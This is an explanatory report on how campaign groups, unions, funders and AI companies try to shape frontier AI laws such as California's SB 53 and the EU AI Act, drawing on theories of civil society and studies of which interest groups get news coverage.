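# Civil society advocacy, media access and the regulation of frontier AI

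## Who is trying to influence frontier AI rules, and what does media access mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those that now run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union and California have passed laws that apply to these models, and members of the US Congress have proposed another. Campaign groups, unions, professional bodies, foundations and the AI companies themselves try to shape such laws, partly by talking to officials and getting their views into the news.

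Because the most capable models keep changing, legislators need a measurable proxy for capability. They have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The act's text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards that total. Most of the duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

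The EU's AI Act has lower compute thresholds than California's act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10^23 operations is a sign that a model counts as "general-purpose". Above 10^25, the act presumes that the model matches the most advanced models and carries "systemic risk". A company can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. The heavier European duties can therefore apply to a model trained with a tenth of the compute that would bring it under California's act.

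Developers can easily check whether they meet a compute or revenue threshold, but neither threshold measures danger. Three business associations told California's legislators that small companies can build risky models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. An expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar warning about thresholds based on company size. The legislators kept the revenue threshold but conceded in the act's findings that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law might then be needed.

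### What governments can require

Disclosure is the lightest requirement. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The act sets no standard for the framework, but the developer must follow what it publishes. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

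Testing rules go further by requiring a company to examine its models. The European Commission requires providers of systemic-risk models to run evaluations with standardised protocols, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. It set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines. An audit adds an outsider who checks the company's account. SB 53 once required independent audits from 2030, but its author dropped them in September 2025, in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns".

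Liability rules determine who pays after harm has happened, and they are separate from fines for failing to file a report. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that California's SB 53 imposes no downstream liability on developers. A government can also reserve the power to block a release, by licensing models in advance or by ordering one off the market. SB 53 requires no such licence, and a developer publishes its report before or at release without needing approval. Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

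The United States is also divided over whether the federal government or the states should set AI rules. Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Without that floor, a group that wins a strong law in California could lose everything it gained there to a weaker federal law.

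### Who takes part

The legislative record on SB 53 is a convenient way to see who is trying to influence frontier AI rules, because California publishes the names of organisations that register a position. It lists fifty-six entries in support, three of them from one group, Encode. Another five entries opposed the bill outright, and four opposed it unless amended. The record covers only one bill in one state, and some positions may predate the last amendments. The tally is also a poor guide to power, given what the nine opponents obtained.

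AI safety groups worry mainly about catastrophic misuse and about systems that escape human control. Two of them, the Secure AI Project and Encode Justice, were among the bill's three sponsors, the California term for outside organisations that propose a bill and work to pass it. Civil rights and digital rights groups usually come to AI from work on surveillance and discrimination. One is the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Its director, Alan Butler, has argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Another is the American Civil Liberties Union, which sued the facial-recognition company Clearview AI in 2020.

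Several consumer and child-safety groups supported SB 53, including Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, although the bill concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and has little to do with children's screen use. Unions also supported it, including the California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California. The act gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body that will plan a public computing cluster.

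Scientific and professional bodies contribute expertise and sometimes write their own rules. The engineers' association IEEE publishes a series of standards on the ethics of technology. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, registered in support of SB 53. Philanthropic funders take part indirectly, by funding campaigners. In Europe, the European AI & Society Fund and Civitates together fund the work of more than 80 organisations, according to the Fund's *Closing the expertise gap*.

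Trade associations do much of the public arguing for business. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote a joint letter asking for, among other things, a 60-day period in which a company could correct a violation before facing a penalty. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the only frontier developer to register a position under its own name, and it supported the bill. In its letter, it argued that SB 53 would write into law what it and other leading laboratories already did, and that without such a law competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. That may well be true, but such a law would also bind Anthropic's rivals while requiring little change from Anthropic, so a company's support for regulation needs as much scrutiny as its opposition.

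Employees sometimes act independently of their employers by signing public letters or reporting concerns to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general. The bill also covered contractors until it was amended in September.

### Where civil society ends

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's supporters as "a large coalition of civil society, labor, AI safety groups, and Anthropic". Read literally, this list places unions and AI safety groups outside civil society, though many scholars would include them. Michael Edwards's *Civil society*, written while he ran the Ford Foundation's governance and civil society unit, lists the place of business among the questions scholars have not settled. They disagree partly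 because the term can mean a set of voluntary associations, a good kind of society, or the public sphere in which citizens argue, and there are theories built on each meaning. A company is not a voluntary association, but its chief executive takes part in the public sphere when he publishes an essay.

*AI Governance* (2025), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, defines civil society as groups and individuals who "operate independently from the state and private sectors", including unions, academics and whistleblowers. Independence is a sensible criterion but an awkward one for AI, because companies hold so much of the money and expertise.

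A nonprofit that depends on a grant from an AI company is still legally a voluntary association, and the company may never have asked it to change a sentence, but money can still decide which questions anyone works on. In *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, a chapter from CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil society organisations, Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute described this pattern in India. She said funds are plentiful for work on guardrails or a safety institute, but vanish once a researcher suggests that policing or welfare may not need AI at all. This is one person's testimony, and she was speaking of many kinds of funders. But the pattern can arise without anyone acting in bad faith, because the critics run out of money first. Excluding every group that has taken company money would be too blunt a remedy, since it would treat a small unrestricted gift like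 a full subsidy.

A group that depends on one wealthy donor may be free of both state and industry and still speak for almost nobody. Edwards wanted a more democratic relationship between grassroots constituencies and the nonprofits that claim to speak for them, and a group without members has no such constituency to answer to. If the donor also owns a stake in an AI company, the group's independence is doubtful too. But foundations fund a large part of digital rights work in Europe, and few people would exclude those groups from civil society for that reason. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) argue in *Civil Society* that such organisations need lasting resources to stay independent.

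Laboratory staff who sign an open letter draw salaries from the company and may own shares in it, so they fail a strict test of independence from the private sector. But they may also be the only people who know what they are warning about. Renaissance Numérique counts whistleblowers as civil society, and California's whistleblower rules rest on a similar idea, that an employee can have a public duty that the employer does not share. A letter that management circulates for signature is different, because nobody outside the company can tell how freely the staff signed.

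From here on, civil society means voluntary associations and public debate outside the state, excluding firms and the associations that represent them. The report still covers firms as competitors for the attention of the same officials and journalists, but counting them as civil society would make it impossible to ask whether business gains more from advocacy than everyone else does. A nonprofit that takes company money or relies on a single donor counts as civil society if it decides its own positions, though its funding affects how far to trust those positions. Employees who speak in their own names also count.

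### Access, resources and paid space

Media access means appearing in the news as a source whose view a journalist reports. Media resources are the things that make this more likely, such as money, press staff, famous spokespeople, contacts among journalists and an outlet of one's own. People often treat the two as the same thing, which makes the claim that rich organisations get more coverage true by definition. Researchers can test that claim only if they define the two separately. An engineer who resigns in protest can make the front page without a press office, and a well-staffed association can send out press releases that no newspaper prints.

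CCIA gained media access by employing an economist. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast printed the figure but added that it rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so the reporter still controlled how it was presented. EPIC's strength is its lawyers. Kate Keith's (2026) report on a December debate, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, covered CCIA, EPIC and a Utah legislator together, so all three had access on that occasion.

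This kind of coverage is earned media, meaning that a journalist or editor chooses to give it. Opinion articles also count as earned media because an editor decides whether to run them, even though the author writes the words. Paid media is advertising and sponsored content, including election committees' advertisements. The buyer controls the message, and readers may discount it for that reason. A group's own newsletter or website is a resource, and it produces media access only when a news outlet picks up something from it.

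Media access also does not prove influence. In November 2023 AI Forensics and Amnesty International published an investigation into the effects of TikTok's recommendations on teenagers, which the press covered. In February 2024 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. Renaissance Numérique presents this as an example of successful advocacy, and it may be one. The groups were heard and got a step they had wanted, but the order of events does not show whether the Commission would have acted anyway.

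### How few organisations try

Most civil society organisations never compete for coverage of AI policy. *AI and Civil Society* reports on a survey that the CIVICUS alliance sent to its member organisations, which received 293 responses. Only 17 percent of respondents, or about 50 organisations, said that they try to influence how others develop, deploy or regulate AI. Nearly half do no such work, and about a third said they would like to. By contrast, 230 respondents said their organisations use AI, mostly in limited ways.

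Respondents mainly blamed a lack of money and of staff who understand the technology. A Ugandan organisation told CIVICUS that it could not afford to attend the forums where it might meet policymakers. Forty-five percent of respondents also pointed to institutions' lack of openness about when and how they use AI systems, and 38 percent to developers' silence about how the systems work.

The 17 percent is a rough figure. CIVICUS surveyed its own network, and its *Introduction and Methodology* gives neither a response rate nor a breakdown by country. Organisations interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, which would raise the share. The questions also covered all kinds of AI, and many of the answers concern facial recognition, policing and other government uses, so the share that works on frontier models is likely even smaller. That share could be much higher among groups based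 in Washington or Brussels, which are less affected by the visa rules, travel costs and fear of official retaliation that many respondents described.

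## What do theories of civil society predict?

Theories of civil society differ over what voluntary associations do. Some writers have thought that they strengthen ordinary citizens against the state. Others have thought that they help a ruling group keep the public's consent, or that they alert legislators to problems officials have missed. Political scientists, most of them American, have also asked which interests, including business, manage to organise and which get what they want from government. These accounts predict different things about whose advocacy succeeds, and some contradict each other.

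### Tocqueville on numbers and newspapers

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued that citizens of democratic societies are weak individually. An aristocrat could carry out large projects alone because he could command his dependants, but equal and independent citizens can command nobody, so they achieve little unless they learn to combine by choice. If they don't, government takes over more and more tasks, people lose the habit of cooperating, and they come to need government even more. Tocqueville also distrusted governments as promoters of opinion, because people cannot easily tell a government's advice from its commands. He wanted associations to replace the powerful individuals whom equality had removed.

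His example was the temperance movement. When he first heard that 100,000 Americans had publicly sworn off spirits, he took it for a joke, because he didn't see why they couldn't just drink water at home. Later he decided that a public pledge by so many people worked like a nobleman dressing plainly to discourage luxury. He thought that in France each of them would have written separately to the government, asking it to keep an eye on the public houses.

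An association of ordinary citizens has to be large to have any power, but its members live far apart and have little time. Tocqueville believed that only a newspaper could let them find one another and act together without meeting. It prints an idea that many people have had separately, brings those people together, and then keeps them in touch. He added that a newspaper survives only by publishing views that many people share, so it already represents an association of its readers. That inference fails if a rich owner or a political party covers the newspaper's losses.

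Members of political associations also learn how to cooperate, and unlike people who join a trading company, they don't risk their savings while learning. Tocqueville called these associations "large free schools" and expected their members to use the same skills elsewhere. He claimed that a big group can be easier to assemble than a small one, because ten thousand citizens will see the strength they would gain by uniting in cases where a thousand would not. If he was right, advocacy succeeds when it has many members and a press through which they can coordinate. But he conceded that a few powerful people combine more easily than a crowd, since they can get to know one another and each contributes a lot.

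### Gramsci on consent

Antonio Gramsci, a leader of the Italian Communist Party, was less confident that associations check power. In *The Intellectuals*, written in prison under Mussolini and published posthumously, Gramsci (1949) defined civil society as all the organisations commonly called private. He argued that the state can coerce people, while the dominant group obtains their consent through civil society. He attributed this consent to the prestige the group gains from its position in production, and called this kind of leadership hegemony.

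Gramsci argued that intellectuals organise that consent, and he used the term broadly to include engineers, economists and the people who design a legal system. In his account, every important economic group produces its own specialists. A group rising to dominance also tries to win over established intellectuals, such as clergy and scholars, who see themselves as independent.

In *Selections from the Prison Notebooks*, Gramsci argued that to gain consent, a leading group must take account of the interests of the people it leads and make real sacrifices for them. But these sacrifices "cannot touch the essential", by which he meant the group's decisive role in the economy. He also described newspapers and associations as organs of public opinion, which rulers sometimes multiply artificially so that force seems to rest on majority consent. When neither force nor consent will work, he wrote,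 rulers may buy their opponents' leaders.

Challengers can still gain ground in civil society. Gramsci argued that in Russia the state had been everything and civil society had barely formed, whereas in the West a sturdy civil society stood behind the state when it was shaken. Revolutionaries in the West could not win by attacking the state directly. They would have to win over civil society piece by piece, in a long struggle he called a "war of position". The political theorist Andrew Arato, in a lexicon entry for Reset DOC, calls this an instrumental view of associations. Gramsci valued their independence for what it could help to bring about, and did not share Tocqueville's belief that people practise democracy in them.

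On this account, critics of a dominant group will often win concessions, but these will leave the group's economic position intact. The prediction is hard to test because a sceptic can dismiss any concession as inessential once the group has made it, so anyone testing it has to say in advance which powers count as essential. It is also not enough to find out who gained from a decision. Gramsci himself thought it simplistic to explain a political movement by who profits directly from it.

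### Habermas and Fraser on the public sphere

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas put public argument at the centre of democracy. In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), he described how private people in the eighteenth century began to debate state policy in coffee houses and newspapers, under a convention that rank did not count. The encyclopedia article *Civil Society/Public Sphere* recounts the decline he saw afterwards. More people joined the debate, but the quality of argument fell. Public relations agents and opinion polls replaced discussion, and powerful organisations could again manage opinion from above.

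Thirty years later, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas gave associations a more hopeful role. As the sociologist Helmut Anheier summarises his view, they form spontaneously, pick up problems people feel in private life, then "condense and amplify" them and pass them on to the political realm. Habermas pictured parliament, the courts, the administration and the parties as the centre of politics, with associations and movements on the periphery. In his account, intellectuals, concerned professionals or self-appointed advocates usually notice a new problem first. Small journals and associations take it up, a movement may form around it, and the mass media carry the dispute to a wider public. The problem reaches the formal agenda only after this. His examples included nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and ecological damage.

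Officials and legislators usually settle matters by routine, and Habermas accepted that signals from civil society are generally too weak to change their decisions in the short run. In a perceived crisis, people pay more attention and reject routine answers, and groups that officials had ignored can suddenly set the agenda. He also thought money was of limited use in public debate, because an opinion loses credibility once people discover that someone secretly paid to promote it.

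Habermas (2006) later named two conditions for public debate to work in this way. The media must be independent of the interests around them, and there must be feedback between informed elite debate and a responsive civil society. If both hold, small groups that have spotted a real problem should succeed mainly during crises, and through the press. Sceptics doubt that existing democracies come close to meeting these conditions. *The Talking Cure in Habermas's Republic* (Cook, 2001) argues that only a far more democratic system would give all citizens a real opportunity to debate at length the issues that affect them. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because campaigners and reporters help create the perception of crisis that is supposed to explain the campaigners' success.

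In her 1990 essay *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser agreed that critical theory needs something like Habermas's concept of the public sphere but disputed his version of it. She argued that people who agree to ignore differences of status remain unequal. The dominant group's way of speaking is treated as neutral, so others have trouble being heard and sometimes cannot find the words for what they mean. A single public makes this worse because it leaves subordinate groups nowhere to talk among themselves.

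Such groups have therefore often built publics of their own, which Fraser called "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example was the American feminist movement, which had its own journals, bookshops, publishers and conferences. Women in the movement developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" and took them into wider debate. Most people regarded domestic violence as a private matter until feminists argued, over many years, that it was a public one. Fraser acknowledged that some counterpublics are neither democratic nor egalitarian.

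Fraser also distinguished "weak publics", which only form opinions, from "strong publics" such as parliaments, which also make decisions. A group can therefore change how people talk about a problem and still have no part in the decision. Arato, in the same entry for Reset DOC, thinks that civil society should limit itself to influence, and that trying to give its publics the power to decide leads back to revolutionary politics. If Fraser is right, advocates who already speak like officials will be heard first, and excluded groups will succeed late and only after they have built their own forums.

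### Which interests organise?

American pluralists were more optimistic about unorganised people. David Truman, in *The Governmental Process* (1951), argued that groups form when a disturbance, such as an economic slump or a new technology, disrupts people's established relationships. Those who lose out organise to restore their position, and their rivals organise in response. Even people without an organisation have some influence, because politicians know that they might form one if provoked. Many people also belong to several groups, so a leader who pushes one demand too far risks splitting the membership.

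Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) tested a similar view in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl traced who had influenced decisions on party nominations, urban redevelopment and the public schools, and found that few people apart from the mayor had much influence in more than one of these areas. Residents had very unequal amounts of money, time, expertise and popularity, but someone short of one resource often had another, and most used only a fraction of what they had. When a developer planned to put up cheap metal houses in a working-class district, neighbours who had taken little interest in politics organised and stopped him. Pluralists therefore expect that no one kind of group will win on every issue, and that people who care intensely about a decision will have a fair chance of changing it.

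Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl had studied only questions that had become public issues. Powerful people may benefit most from keeping a question off the agenda, and a researcher who studies only decisions will miss this. This makes pluralism look better supported than it is, though a demand that nobody raises is very hard to study.

The economist Mancur Olson disputed Truman's premise that people with a common interest will organise to pursue it. A numerical example illustrates his argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a proposed rule would bring five companies $100 million a year, split equally, and cost 100 million consumers $2 each. The consumers would lose $200 million in total, twice what the companies would gain. Suppose also that either side could decide the matter with a $5 million campaign.

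Each company would gain $20 million from the rule, so any one of them could pay for the whole $5 million campaign and still come out $15 million ahead. The consumers could fund their own campaign with five cents each. But a consumer who pays nothing still saves $2 if the campaign succeeds, and one person's five cents will not decide whether it does. Each consumer therefore does better by letting the others pay, and the campaign may never start. More generally, a group member has reason to pay for a collective good alone when *fV* > *C*, where *V* is the group's total gain, *f* is the member's share of that gain and *C* is the cost. In this example, *fV* is $20 million for a company and $2 for a consumer.

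Large groups can overcome the free-rider problem by compelling people to join, as a union does in a closed shop, or by offering members something outsiders cannot get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Olson called these members-only benefits selective incentives and thought that much lobbying by large organisations was a by-product of them. He would expect small groups with large stakes to succeed, along with large organisations that have something to sell or can compel people to join. Tocqueville's ten thousand citizens may well see the strength they would gain by uniting, but on Olson's reasoning each would still prefer to let the others do the work.

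Large citizen groups do exist, however, and many offer their members little beyond the chance to support a cause. Olson admitted that his theory suited economic groups better than charitable or religious ones. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), Jack Walker surveyed American associations and found that foundations, wealthy individuals and government agencies had often paid to set such groups up. Patrons solve the free-rider problem only for causes that appeal to them, so whether a group forms may depend less on how many people share an interest than on whether one of them is rich.

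In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider complained that business and better-off people dominated the organised groups he examined. He wrote that the pluralists' heavenly chorus "sings with a strong upper-class accent". He put more hope in the spread of conflict. Onlookers at a fight nearly always outnumber the fighters and can decide the result by joining in, so the winning side wants to keep the fight private and the losing side has reason to involve them.

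Schattschneider expected business to win disputes that stay among organised groups, and its opponents to do better when they bring in voters, political parties or another level of government. This is risky because the newcomers have their own concerns and may change what the dispute is about. He trusted parties more than associations to widen conflicts, because a party needs a majority and must seek support from people who belong to no group.

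### Business power and public attention

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has an advantage that does not depend on lobbying, because companies in a market economy decide where to invest and how many people to employ, and everyone else depends on the results. A government can forbid companies to do many things, but it cannot easily order them to invest, so it has to offer them inducements. Politicians who expect voters to blame them for lost jobs therefore have reason to consider what companies want even when no one lobbies them. In a later article, Lindblom compared the market to a prison because reforms that hurt profits are punished by lower investment, even if no company intends to punish anyone.

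Business should then win with or without media access, above all on questions that affect investment. But its record is uneven. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American companies lost a series of fights over environmental and consumer protection from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s and then regained influence. The government depended on private investment throughout, so that dependence alone cannot explain the change. Vogel thought the state of the economy mattered, because people worry less about driving away investment when they feel prosperous.

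In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sought to explain regulatory politics by sorting policies according to whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: both sides organise, and neither wins for good | Entrepreneurial politics: the payers resist, and a skilled advocate must rouse the public |
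| **Many people pay** | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually win, with little public notice | Majoritarian politics: few groups organise, and the outcome depends on public opinion and leaders' beliefs |

Client politics follows directly from Olson's argument. Olson could not easily explain why governments had imposed costly rules on well-organised industries to benefit people who had no organisation. Wilson explained this with entrepreneurial politics, in which an advocate can sometimes win such rules by exploiting a scandal and putting the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did so with car safety. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in 1965, the public learned the next year that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him, and Congress passed a federal safety law a few months later. The success of advocacy for the many therefore depends heavily on finding such an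 advocate and such a moment. Policies can also move between Wilson's categories, because people act on the costs they perceive. An industry can shift a policy to another category by persuading consumers that they will pay for it.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains business influence by salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to an issue. It compares the politics of hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, using the amount of press coverage as one measure of salience. Managers generally got the takeover rules they wanted, under governments of both the left and the right. Few voters cared about takeover law, so politicians had little reason to master it. They deferred to managers' expertise and often left the details to informal committees on which business was strongly represented. Managers had much less control over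 the rules on executive pay, which made voters angry.

According to Culpepper, business wins when few people are watching and loses much of its advantage when many are. Lindblom's mechanism operates at any level of attention, so comparing disputes in the same industry that attract little and much attention can help test one account against the other. Culpepper's view is closer to Habermas's, although Habermas expected associations to benefit from public attention and Culpepper expected political parties to respond to it to win votes. On Culpepper's account, a campaign group might harm its opponents most simply by drawing attention to an issue, even if politicians then adopt a policy the group never proposed.

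### Rival predictions for frontier AI

| Theory | Who wins | Through which channel | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tocqueville | Groups with many active members, such as unions and parents' organisations | Members who coordinate through the press | Groups with almost no members repeatedly win AI laws while mass-membership groups fail |
| Gramsci | AI companies keep control of development and release, and their critics win lesser concessions such as disclosure | Experts and associations that present the companies' leadership as natural | A government takes the power to block new models against the companies' united opposition |
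| Habermas | Small groups that identified a danger early | Independent news media, during a perceived crisis | These groups do no better after a serious AI incident than in quiet periods |
| Fraser | Established experts first, and people harmed by AI only later | Excluded groups' own forums, then the general press | People harmed by AI shape the rules early without forums of their own |
| Truman and Dahl | Different groups on different issues | New groups that form in response to AI's effects and use whatever resources they have | The same companies win on disclosure, audits, liability and preemption alike |
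| Olson | A few large developers, and campaign groups with rich patrons | Lobbying paid for by those with the most at stake | Large groups of volunteers regularly defeat developers without patrons or selective incentives |
| Schattschneider | Developers in narrow disputes, their opponents in wide ones | Appeals to voters, parties or another level of government | Developers do just as well after their opponents have widened a dispute |
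| Lindblom | Developers, even when they barely lobby | Officials' fear of losing investment and jobs | Governments that depend on AI investment impose costly duties despite credible threats to leave |
| Wilson | Developers when the public bears the cost, and safety advocates when a skilled entrepreneur leads them | Quiet lobbying for developers, scandal and publicity for advocates | Costly duties on developers pass with no entrepreneur and little publicity |
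| Culpepper | Developers while few voters are paying attention | Technical working groups and officials' deference to company expertise | Developers win as often on issues that voters follow closely as on obscure ones |

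## Which groups get into the news?

Tocqueville, Habermas and Schattschneider each thought that weak groups could gain strength from publicity. Political scientists and sociologists have studied which groups get press coverage in fields such as environmental policy, labour policy and election monitoring, usually by counting how often newspapers mention each group. In study after study, a few groups get most of the mentions and many get none. Researchers agree much less about why, and especially about how much money matters.

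### Why reporters return to the same sources

Reporters on deadline need facts, quotes and somebody credible to explain them, and a group that supplies all three saves them work. In 1982 the communication scholar Oscar Gandy called this an information subsidy, an effort to lower the cost of information for other people so that they will use more of it. Press releases are the usual example. Some of the election monitors Grömping (2019) interviewed for *More Bang for the Buck* go further by opening "situation rooms" on polling day, where journalists can watch them work and use their printers and internet connection. One group lets its volunteers report for news outlets that have no staff in parts of the country, and the outlets run its voter education material for free.

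Campaigners, like companies, can use information subsidies. *Making the News* (Andrews and Caren, 2010) cites research showing that Amnesty International's reports and press releases influenced how *The Economist* and *Newsweek* covered human rights abuses.

Reporters also have their own ideas about whose views count. The American political scientist W. Lance Bennett argued in 1990 that they "index" their coverage to the views they hear in mainstream government debate. If he is right, reporters quote outside critics mainly when some officials already share the criticism, and largely ignore them when officials agree with one another, however good the critics' press releases are. *Diversity in the News?* (Binderkrantz, Chaqués Bonafont and Halpin, 2016) applies similar reasoning to interest groups. Reporters trust groups that have an established position in politics, so the groups that do best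 in private dealings with government should also do best in the press. If so, groups that lack access to officials will struggle to make up for it through the press.

Earlier coverage helps too, because reporters develop a shared sense of who the important sources are and keep calling them. Andrews and Caren found that environmental groups with more press coverage in one year tended to get more later. This doesn't prove that the earlier coverage caused the later coverage, since a group with a gifted spokesperson would get more in both periods.

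Unknown groups can still get into the news. Residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood on a chemical waste dump, formed a small homeowners' association in the 1970s. Allan Mazur later found that local newspapers and the *New York Times* covered the association more often and more favourably than they covered officials and businesses. But the residents were living with the hazard, so reporters could hardly tell the story without them, an advantage most campaign groups lack.

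### How unequal the coverage is

*Diversity in the News?* counts how often groups appeared in two newspapers each in the United Kingdom, Spain and Denmark. The count covers every front page for a year, and the first section and business section of half of all editions, but excludes non-political articles and stories that showed a group in a bad light. In the two British papers, *The Guardian* and *The Daily Telegraph*, 693 groups made 3,266 appearances. Just 43 of those groups accounted for half the appearances, averaging about 38 each. The other 650 groups averaged about 2.5.

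Coverage was even more concentrated in the other two countries.

| Country | Appearances | Groups that received half of them | Average for each of those groups | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,266 | 43 of 693 | 38 | 0.84 |
| Denmark | 3,672 | 25 of about 500 | 73 | 0.80 |
| Spain | 1,754 | 7, or 2 percent of the total | 125 | 0.72 |

The diversity score is a normalised version of Shannon's *H*, which is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all groups, where *p* is a group's share of all appearances. Dividing *H* by the logarithm of the number of groups gives a score from 0, when one group makes every appearance, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. The score is easy to misread, because the British figure of 0.84 looks close to equality even though 6 percent of the groups got half the coverage.

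These figures also leave out every group that the newspapers never mentioned. Studies that start from a list of organisations and then search the news for them can count the groups that got no coverage. Andrews and Caren surveyed 187 local environmental organisations in North Carolina and found 2,095 articles about them in 11 daily newspapers over two years, but 41 percent of the organisations received no coverage. Grömping compiled a list of 1,176 groups that monitor elections in 118 countries. Of the 950 groups he could search for in domestic newspapers, 71 percent got no mention in the two months before or after their country's last national election, while 14 groups appeared in more than 5 percent of domestic stories about the election.

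In Switzerland, researchers can identify groups that are missing from news coverage, because any organisation may comment on a draft law in a formal consultation. Voters later decide on some of these laws in a referendum. In a master's thesis at the University of Geneva, *From Consultation to Referendum*, Huber (2025) listed the 1,505 groups that had commented on 40 federal laws that went through both stages. He then searched six newspapers for stories about each law that mentioned those groups. About 91 percent of the groups were not mentioned during the consultations, and 84 percent were not mentioned during the referendum campaigns. The 20 most-mentioned groups, just over 1 percent of the total, received 58 percent of all mentions.

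Huber puts the Gini coefficient at 0.95, where 0 means equal coverage and 1 means a single group received everything. Much of this inequality comes from the groups with no mentions, since the coefficient would already be 0.84 if 84 percent of groups got nothing and the rest shared the coverage equally. Huber also credited mentions of cantonal branches to their national organisations, which adds to the leaders' totals. Some of the unmentioned groups may not have wanted coverage, since an association that objects to one technical clause has little reason to contact a newspaper.

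American researchers had reached gloomy conclusions earlier. Lucig Danielian and Benjamin Page (1994) studied interest groups on television news and found that different groups appeared on different issues. Grömping counts them among the scholars who see little chance for outside voices to become prominent. Trevor Thrall (2006) examined 244 American groups and, in Huber's summary, found that the largest and richest dominated the news. Thrall called it a myth that groups without inside access can compensate by going to the press.

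### Does business get more than its share?

In the three-country study, "economic groups" got more coverage than citizen groups, but that category includes trade unions as well as business associations, professional bodies and associations of public institutions such as local authorities. Unions had the highest average, at almost 19 appearances each. The three most visible groups in Britain were the Confederation of British Industry, Unite the Union and the Trades Union Congress. These numbers therefore don't show that business dominates the news, since a press that repeatedly quotes the same 43 organisations can still quote both sides of a wage dispute.

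In Huber's Swiss data, business associations made up 26 percent of the groups during referendum campaigns and received 42 percent of the mentions. Citizen groups made up 40 percent and received 27 percent. Unions were under 2 percent of the groups but received 11 percent of the mentions, and a single federation accounted for almost three-quarters of the unions' total over both stages. Relative to their share of the groups, unions were more overrepresented than business. This measure is doubtful, though, because it counts a federation that speaks for hundreds of thousands of workers the same as a club with 30 members. *Diversity in the News?* acknowledges that nobody knows what an unbiased pattern would look like.

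Switzerland also offers an indirect test of Culpepper's idea that business loses its advantage when the public pays attention. He was writing about policy outcomes, but one might expect something similar in the news. Mentions rose from 745 during the consultations to 3,517 during the referendum campaigns, and the number of groups with at least one mention rose from 142 to 247. The order of prominence hardly changed, with the business share falling from 45 to 42 percent and the citizen group share rising from 22 to 27 percent. Huber found no statistically significant difference in how much the two kinds of group gained.

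Many of these studies may understate the presence of business because they count associations with members or supporters, which leaves out a chief executive who speaks for one company. Müller and Aizenberg included companies when they analysed more than 13,000 articles on six policy issues in *The Guardian* and *The Times* from 2012 to 2017. They describe corporations as the most overrepresented type of organisation in the news. Companies were more likely to appear in technical articles for specialists, as Müller and Aizenberg had expected, but also in easily readable ones, which they had expected companies to avoid for fear of public criticism. The method cannot show whether companies sought the coverage or reporters approached them.

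The subject of the story also makes a large difference. In the three-country data, economic groups accounted for 97 percent of appearances in stories about the labour market but only 16 percent in stories about refugees and immigration. An average across all subjects is therefore a poor guide to any particular subject, including AI.

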